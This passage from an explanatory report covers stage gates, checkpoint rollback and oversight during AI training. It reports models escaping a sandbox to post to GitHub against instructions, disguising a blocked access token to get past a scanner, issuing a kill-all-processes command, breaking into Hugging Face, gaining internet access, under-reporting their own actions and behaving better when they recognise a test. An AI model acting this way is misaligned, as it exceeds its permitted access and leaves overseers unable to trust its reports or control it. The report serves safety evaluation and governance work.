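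This experiment is weak evidence about training stages. In each cycle, the program gave the model feedback in a new prompt and collected a revised answer, so the experiment did not test drift caused by changing the model's parameters. It also had no comparison run without the monitor, so the low drift may have had nothing to do with the monitor. The paper also gives conflicting basic figures, with the share of tasks that settled on a stable answer listed as both 27.5% and 91.5%, and the number of calibration tasks as both 6 and 18.

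More generally, the index measures how much responses change, not whether they get worse. Correcting a false answer changes its meaning, and a policy could start inventing facts without changing its vocabulary or format much. The index would be more useful as a signal to look more closely than as a test for moving to the next stage. Its comparison with the original model, its separate constraint checks and its labelled calibration data are worth copying.

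### Returning to an earlier checkpoint

Ba and colleagues used regular checks to decide when to undo training. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5-Turbo, an image generator, on CLIP, ICT, HPS and HP together. Every 100 updates, GPT-4o compared new images with one from the original generator and with examples of the damage that each reward typically causes. The run went as follows:

1. At update 200, the images had excessive colour, distorted sharpness and vertical stripes, which are typical of HPS. The program removed HPS, returned to the checkpoint from update 100 and continued with the other three rewards.
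2. The checks at updates 300, 400 and 500 found no problems.
3. At update 600, the images had lost detail and become pixelated, which is typical of CLIP. The program removed CLIP and returned to update 500.
4. Training on ICT and HP stayed stable up to update 800, when the program switched to a method that explores more freely.

GPT-4o's diagnoses matched human experts' labels on 90.5% of 200 images. The checks accounted for about 0.4% of the training cost.

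One comparison nearly isolates the benefit of these checks. Without them, 7.4% of images from the first phase's method beat the original generator's on all four rewards, and 7.2% were worse on all four. With the checks, these figures were 14.9% and 4.3%. The four rewards are imperfect measures, but human raters also preferred images from the full method to the original generator's 76% of the time. The approach depends on knowing in advance what each reward's failures look like. Visible stripes are also easier to recognize than a language model's growing tendency to flatter users, for example.

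For language models, *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) gives some evidence that returning to an earlier checkpoint need not lose much task performance. The study fine-tuned models on insecure code for 40 updates and saved a checkpoint every five. On average, the models had learned 93% of the task before broader misalignment appeared. In five of the seven runs that became misaligned, stopping early would have avoided the misalignment while keeping at least 90% of task performance. A developer can only return to an earlier checkpoint if one was saved during the stage, so it is worth saving and testing several before the final gate.

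### Deciding what to do

A faulty reward needs a different response from a badly chosen weight. Lowering the weight on a faulty reward reduces the exploit's advantage but doesn't remove it. In the earlier loophole example, halving the reward's weight at a $\beta$ of 0.1 cuts use of the loophole from 60% to 10%, which is still about a hundred times the reference model's rate. A lower weight also weakens the reward's useful guidance. Other rewards can outweigh the exploit's advantage only if they detect the exploit.

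Another reason, according to Ba and colleagues, is that prompts differ in how high a score an honest response can earn. Training that keeps raising the total score can therefore push responses to some prompts past that limit, and changing the weights does not set a limit for each prompt. In their experiments, four sets of fixed weights produced images that beat the original on both ICT and HP between 26% and 30% of the time, compared with 48% for their full method.

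A developer who finds a faulty reward should remove it and return to an earlier checkpoint. The policy keeps the habits it has already learned even after the reward is removed, and training again from an earlier checkpoint with the same reward would probably lead to the same exploit.

| Finding | Action |
|---|---|
| All targets met and no limit crossed | Advance to the next stage |
| Targets not yet met, scores still improving and no limit crossed | Continue the stage, up to its cap on updates |
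| Results too uncertain to apply the rule | Pause and test more prompts |
| One objective is slipping within its limits, and its reward still agrees with independent tests | Reweight, or add data for that objective, and continue |
| A limit crossed, but the rewards still agree with independent tests | Return to the last checkpoint that passed, then change the weights, data or KL penalty |
| A reward rises while independent tests of the same quality fall | Return to a checkpoint from before the two diverged, and repair or remove the reward |
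| A hazardous ability above its ceiling, a fault that recurs after a return, or serious drift with no known cause | Stop and investigate |

If several rows apply, the developer should follow the lowest one in the table. In the invented check at the start of this section, refusals of harmless requests exceeded their limit, so the developer would return to the stage 3 checkpoint and then check how the safe-behaviour judge scores those refusals. If the scores are low, as they should be, the developer could give helpfulness more weight or add more harmless requests, then run stage 4 again. If the scores are high, the judge is faulty, and the developer should repair it before resuming training.

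## What stage checks miss, and how developers have used them

A checkpoint can satisfy every rule at a stage gate and still have drifted. The change may be in a behaviour that nobody tested, or the developer may have picked the checkpoint because it scored well by chance. The tests may share a flaw with the reward, or the model may behave better when it recognizes a test. Using more prompts reduces the effect of chance but does little about the other problems.

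### Behaviour that nobody tested

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work on its own for long periods. Internal use by employees revealed failures that the company's existing evaluations had missed. Earlier models usually stopped when they hit a restriction, but this one often kept trying.

In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It had been told to post results only to the company's Slack, but under the contest's rules, submissions went on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the isolated environment it ran in, and then posted to GitHub. In another case, a security scanner blocked the model from using an access token, so the model split the token into two pieces, disguised them and rejoined them while the program ran.

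Each step in such a sequence can look acceptable on its own, so a test of single actions can miss the problem. OpenAI paused internal access and turned the failures into new tests. It also trained the model to remember instructions over longer runs and added a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. OpenAI rated all the missed actions as low severity, although one was a command to kill every process the model had permission to stop, which failed only because it timed out. The company then restored limited access.

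Tests built from past failures cover only failures someone has noticed. If stage 3 of the worked plan taught the model to work for hours instead of minutes, the developer would need new tests with hours-long tasks, which the stage 2 baseline might not be able to do at all.

### The luckiest checkpoint

Suppose a developer saves 20 checkpoints during a stage, each of which would answer 70% of all possible test questions correctly. The developer tests each one on 500 different questions. The standard error of each score is about 2.05 points, and the largest of 20 random draws from a bell curve is on average 1.87 standard errors above the mean. The best score will therefore be about

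$$70 + 1.87 \times 2.05 = 73.8.$$

On fresh questions, the same checkpoint would average 70. The developer might mistake the extra 3.8 points for progress, or their later disappearance for drift. If all the checkpoints answer the same questions, they share some of the chance error in their scores, so the overestimate is smaller. It halves to 1.9 points if three-quarters of the variance is shared.

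Selection can also let an unsafe checkpoint pass a gate. In the next example, the ceiling on violations is 3%, the true rate is 4%, and each test uses 500 fresh prompts.

| Equally unsafe checkpoints tested | Chance that at least one passes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 15% |
| 5 | 56% |
| 20 | 96% |

The same thing happens when a developer returns to an earlier checkpoint, changes a weight and reruns the stage until something passes. Developers can avoid this by keeping a set of prompts that they don't use to choose checkpoints, weights or data, and running it once on the chosen checkpoint. If a failure on those prompts leads to more changes, the prompts have become part of the selection, and the developer needs new ones for the next decision.

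### Training on the evidence that monitors use

A separate test can miss the same flaws the reward misses, as the image generator's CLIP and ICT scores did. Training can also make the evidence a later check depends on less reliable. Many monitors look for signs of misbehaviour in a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought. If a grader also reads that reasoning during training and penalizes any mention of cheating, the model can raise its reward by cheating without mentioning it.

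OpenAI found that graders had accidentally seen the models' reasoning during some of the reinforcement learning for its recent models. Its analysis showed no clear decline in how well monitors could read the models, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, by the AI safety organization Redwood Research, mostly agrees with that analysis. Redwood reviewed the published evidence and discussed it with OpenAI staff, which is a weaker check than testing the models independently.

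### Models that recognize a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, jointly reported that evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental OpenAI training run. They also found that this awareness made models less likely to act covertly, so a good score could partly reflect the model's awareness of the test.

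Test recognition could lower the violation rate measured at a gate without any change in ordinary behaviour. A hypothetical policy breaks a rule on 4% of requests in ordinary use but never when it recognizes a test. If one checkpoint recognizes 2% of the test prompts, its measured violation rate is 3.9%. If a later checkpoint recognizes 20.6%, its measured rate is 3.2%, which the gate would record as an improvement. At 50% recognition, the measured rate would be 2%, which would pass a ceiling of 3%.

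Researchers usually estimate awareness from what a model writes in its reasoning, so they miss any awareness it doesn't write down. A developer can still track the estimate and set a separate limit for it. OpenAI recommends this, with thresholds that block further progress, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Replaying situations from real use, as OpenAI did with its long-running model, may also help, because they should be harder to distinguish from ordinary work than invented scenarios are.

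### A robot that passed its gates

Bora (2026), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, gives an example from outside language models. Over four stages, Bora trained a simulated humanoid robot to stand, walk faster, cope with fast arm movements and follow a reference movement with its legs. Several measures that Bora had trusted gave false signs of success.

One was the gate for learning to lift a leg. The program enlarged the movement whenever the robot's joints stayed close enough to the reference, with an average error below about 14 degrees over ten joints and the whole movement. The average was about 4 degrees, and the gate passed at every check. But the hip that should have lifted the leg missed its target by 59 degrees, and the robot kept both feet on the ground. Averaging hid the failure. If one joint in ten misses by 59 degrees for 30% of the movement, it adds only

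$$\frac{59 \times 0.3}{10} \approx 1.8$$

degrees to the average. A check for falls did not help either, because a robot with both feet on the ground rarely falls.

| Measure | Reading | Actual behaviour | Did training exploit the flaw? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average joint error | Within the limit at every check | The robot did not lift its leg | Yes |
| Foot height during training | 61–69% of the target | Random exploration tipped the foot onto its toe, and without it there was no lift | Yes |
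| Falls after a push from one side | 88% for a gentle push, 50% for one four times as fast | Harder pushes caused more falls | No |
| Strongest push survived without a fall in any one direction | No falls | 38% of robots fell when pushed from another direction | No |

The push test went wrong because the program reset all the robots together and pushed them at the same moment, when they were all at the same point in their stride. When Bora randomized the timing, the share of walking robots that fell rose steadily, from 3% for the gentlest push to 47% for the hardest. Testing more robots at the same moment would have made the wrong figure more precise without correcting it. A language model test that words every prompt the same way has a similar weakness.

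Another fault arose between stages because the checkpoints stored the policy but not the difficulty level it had reached. A speed target that had risen to 1.7 metres per second restarted at 1.0 in the next stage and did not rise again for 2,000 iterations, so scores from the two stages came from different tasks. In language model training, the equivalent precaution is to save the data mix, the active objectives and their current weights with each checkpoint.

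Bora recommends measuring the worst joint error instead of the average, confirming that the foot has left the ground, and counting how often a gate blocks advancement. A gate that has never blocked advancement gives no evidence that it can detect failure. In the worked plan, the developer could run the final gate on the stage 2 checkpoint, which should fail on mathematics, coding and unsafe requests.

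The study used a simulation with one training run and one random seed, so the sizes of the errors might not recur. The averaging problem follows from arithmetic, however, and would affect any gate that averages many measurements when only a few of them matter.

### Safety cases and checks during training

Frontier developers have started to require more evidence before training continues. METR, an organization that evaluates advanced models, describes evaluations during training, before deployment and after deployment as typical of the policies it compares in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

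METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* shows what such a schedule could look like, although it is a template policy and does not describe any company's practice. The developer runs a full set of evaluations when a model has used at least four times as much effective compute (computing power adjusted for better methods) as the last one evaluated, and at least every six months. Before scaling up a leading model, the developer also writes a safety case, which a third party must approve. The compute rule alone would not suit the worked plan well, because the later stages probably use far less compute than pretraining and would never trigger it. The six-month rule is meant to catch improvements made after pretraining, but several short stages could fit between two evaluations.

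A safety case is an organized argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan explain in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) that safety-critical industries developed the practice and that its use for frontier AI is still new. A table of test scores could be part of the evidence, but the developer would also have to argue that those tests cover the ways the system could cause harm.

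OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It describes full safety cases as an aspiration, because each new level of capability can bring behaviour that is hard to foresee.

The newsletter writer thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, outlines the accompanying guidelines, which include reviews of training data and graders, stress tests, written dissents, and approval by the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. The developer should also be able to pause a run and return to an earlier checkpoint. thezvi would count an attempted violation as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it, and doubts that the full list would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.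 The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning and are better evidence of what OpenAI intends than of what it does in every run.

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described one safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before external release. These steps are much broader than the training stages in the worked plan. OpenAI says it also requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. It trains frontier models without live internet access because it cannot yet rely fully on alignment to prevent harm.

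A gate at the end of a stage cannot prevent harm while the stage is running, so OpenAI also monitors runs as they happen. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to more thorough automated investigators. If the system flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm; otherwise, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates the monitoring overhead at about 20% of the inference compute (the computing used to run the models) that it covers.

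### Pauses and a shelved release

OpenAI paused or restricted work several times between July and September 2026. The following account comes from its own posts and from press reports based on those posts or on interviews with its staff.

| Date | What OpenAI detected | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| July | Its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts models | Paused frontier models in research clusters on runs that could execute code or use tools to reach the internet, and later paused reinforcement learning on models meant for release for two weeks |
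| 7 August | Astra, an upcoming model, might have reached the Critical level of cyber capability | Required monitoring whenever Astra used tools |
| 20 September | A model in training had exploited a network configuration flaw and gained limited internet access | Halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days |
| Late September | GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than GPT-6 Astra on two aspects of alignment | Cancelled the planned release |

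The length of the September halt comes from IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on OpenAI's November post. According to the report, OpenAI has since built a control that can stop further model output in research runs within 35 seconds.

In August, OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it trained and tested smaller ones. According to its September post *Path to Astra*, it restarted the large run on 28 August. Using smaller runs to decide whether to start a larger one resembles the short trial suggested earlier for stage 3 of the worked plan, but OpenAI wanted evidence of alignment and working safeguards as well as a forecast of scores.

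The decision about GPT-6.1 Astra is the closest of these to a stage gate. In a Wall Street Journal article that thezvi quotes, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was less honest about which actions it had taken. It also went ahead without asking permission and sometimes turned to outside tools when this might be unsafe. OpenAI compared the model with its predecessor on separate measures and rejected it because it did worse on them. The company hopes to run more reinforcement learning from the same base model, which would amount to returning to an earlier checkpoint.

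Anthropic took similar steps. In August, it announced that it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. A forum post, *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, quotes the company as saying it had extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents. Anthropic was also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards.

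Some delays have causes other than a failed check. According to the Greek news report *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (InfoCom, December 2026), Anthropic told TechCrunch that it had delayed pretraining new advanced models by six weeks for reasons unrelated to any safety incident.

### Duties during training and before release

Voluntary rules and legal duties apply at different points. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the High capability level needs adequate safeguards before deployment. A model that reaches the Critical level needs them during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it. Neither level automatically ends the training run. The worked plan is stricter because it stops training if the model crosses the ceiling on hazardous chemistry.

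The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models, and its Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI offers a voluntary way to show compliance. Developers who sign the code's safety chapter agree to run lighter evaluations at trigger points throughout a model's life. They may define these points by training compute or stage of development, among other things, and must justify their choice. They complete the full assessment of systemic risk before putting the model on the market. The code does not require a full assessment after every training stage or set a common pass mark.

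California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model by the time they deploy it. They must also summarize for the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. That duty can apply before release, but it covers the use of a model, not each step in training it.

OpenAI (2026) explained in May how its practices fit these rules. The risk process in its *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models it has deployed externally and, in some cases, internal deployments where a model might get around human oversight. A checkpoint that OpenAI uses only within a training run appears to fall outside that process, but not outside the company's own rules for Critical capabilities.

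OpenAI has since proposed standards that would apply earlier. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's leaders want developers to show that they have adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass an agreed capability threshold, with the first threshold focusing on how well people can monitor the model. The proposal does not settle who would enforce this.

One proposed basis for the thresholds is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and do not reflect gains from step-by-step reasoning. Because a threshold based on perplexity alone could overlook much of what reinforcement learning changes, OpenAI would combine it with other evaluations.

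### What outsiders can confirm

Outside evidence supports some parts of these accounts better than others. METR published its own investigation of the Hugging Face attack in August 2026. The long-running model's GitHub submission was public, and OpenAI notes that several later contest entries cite it. But the public account of why OpenAI rejected GPT-6.1 Astra comes from the company, and newspaper coverage does not independently confirm the test results. InfoCom reports that outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's published perplexity figures because the figures come from the company's internal code.

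More direct checks began in November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi reports that OpenAI signed agreements with the outside assessors Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the evaluation, the assessors can see model checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and talk to the researchers responsible. thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

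Apollo's team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months. It will examine whether training rewarded models for subverting their developers' intentions, whether demanding tests can provoke such behaviour, and whether models have attempted it in internal use. It will also assess whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind such behaviour. These questions address several gaps in stage checks, because a clean test result is stronger evidence if training did not reward hiding the behaviour and a monitor could have caught it.

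Apollo plans to publish two reports, which will include the questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but may not request removals because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.
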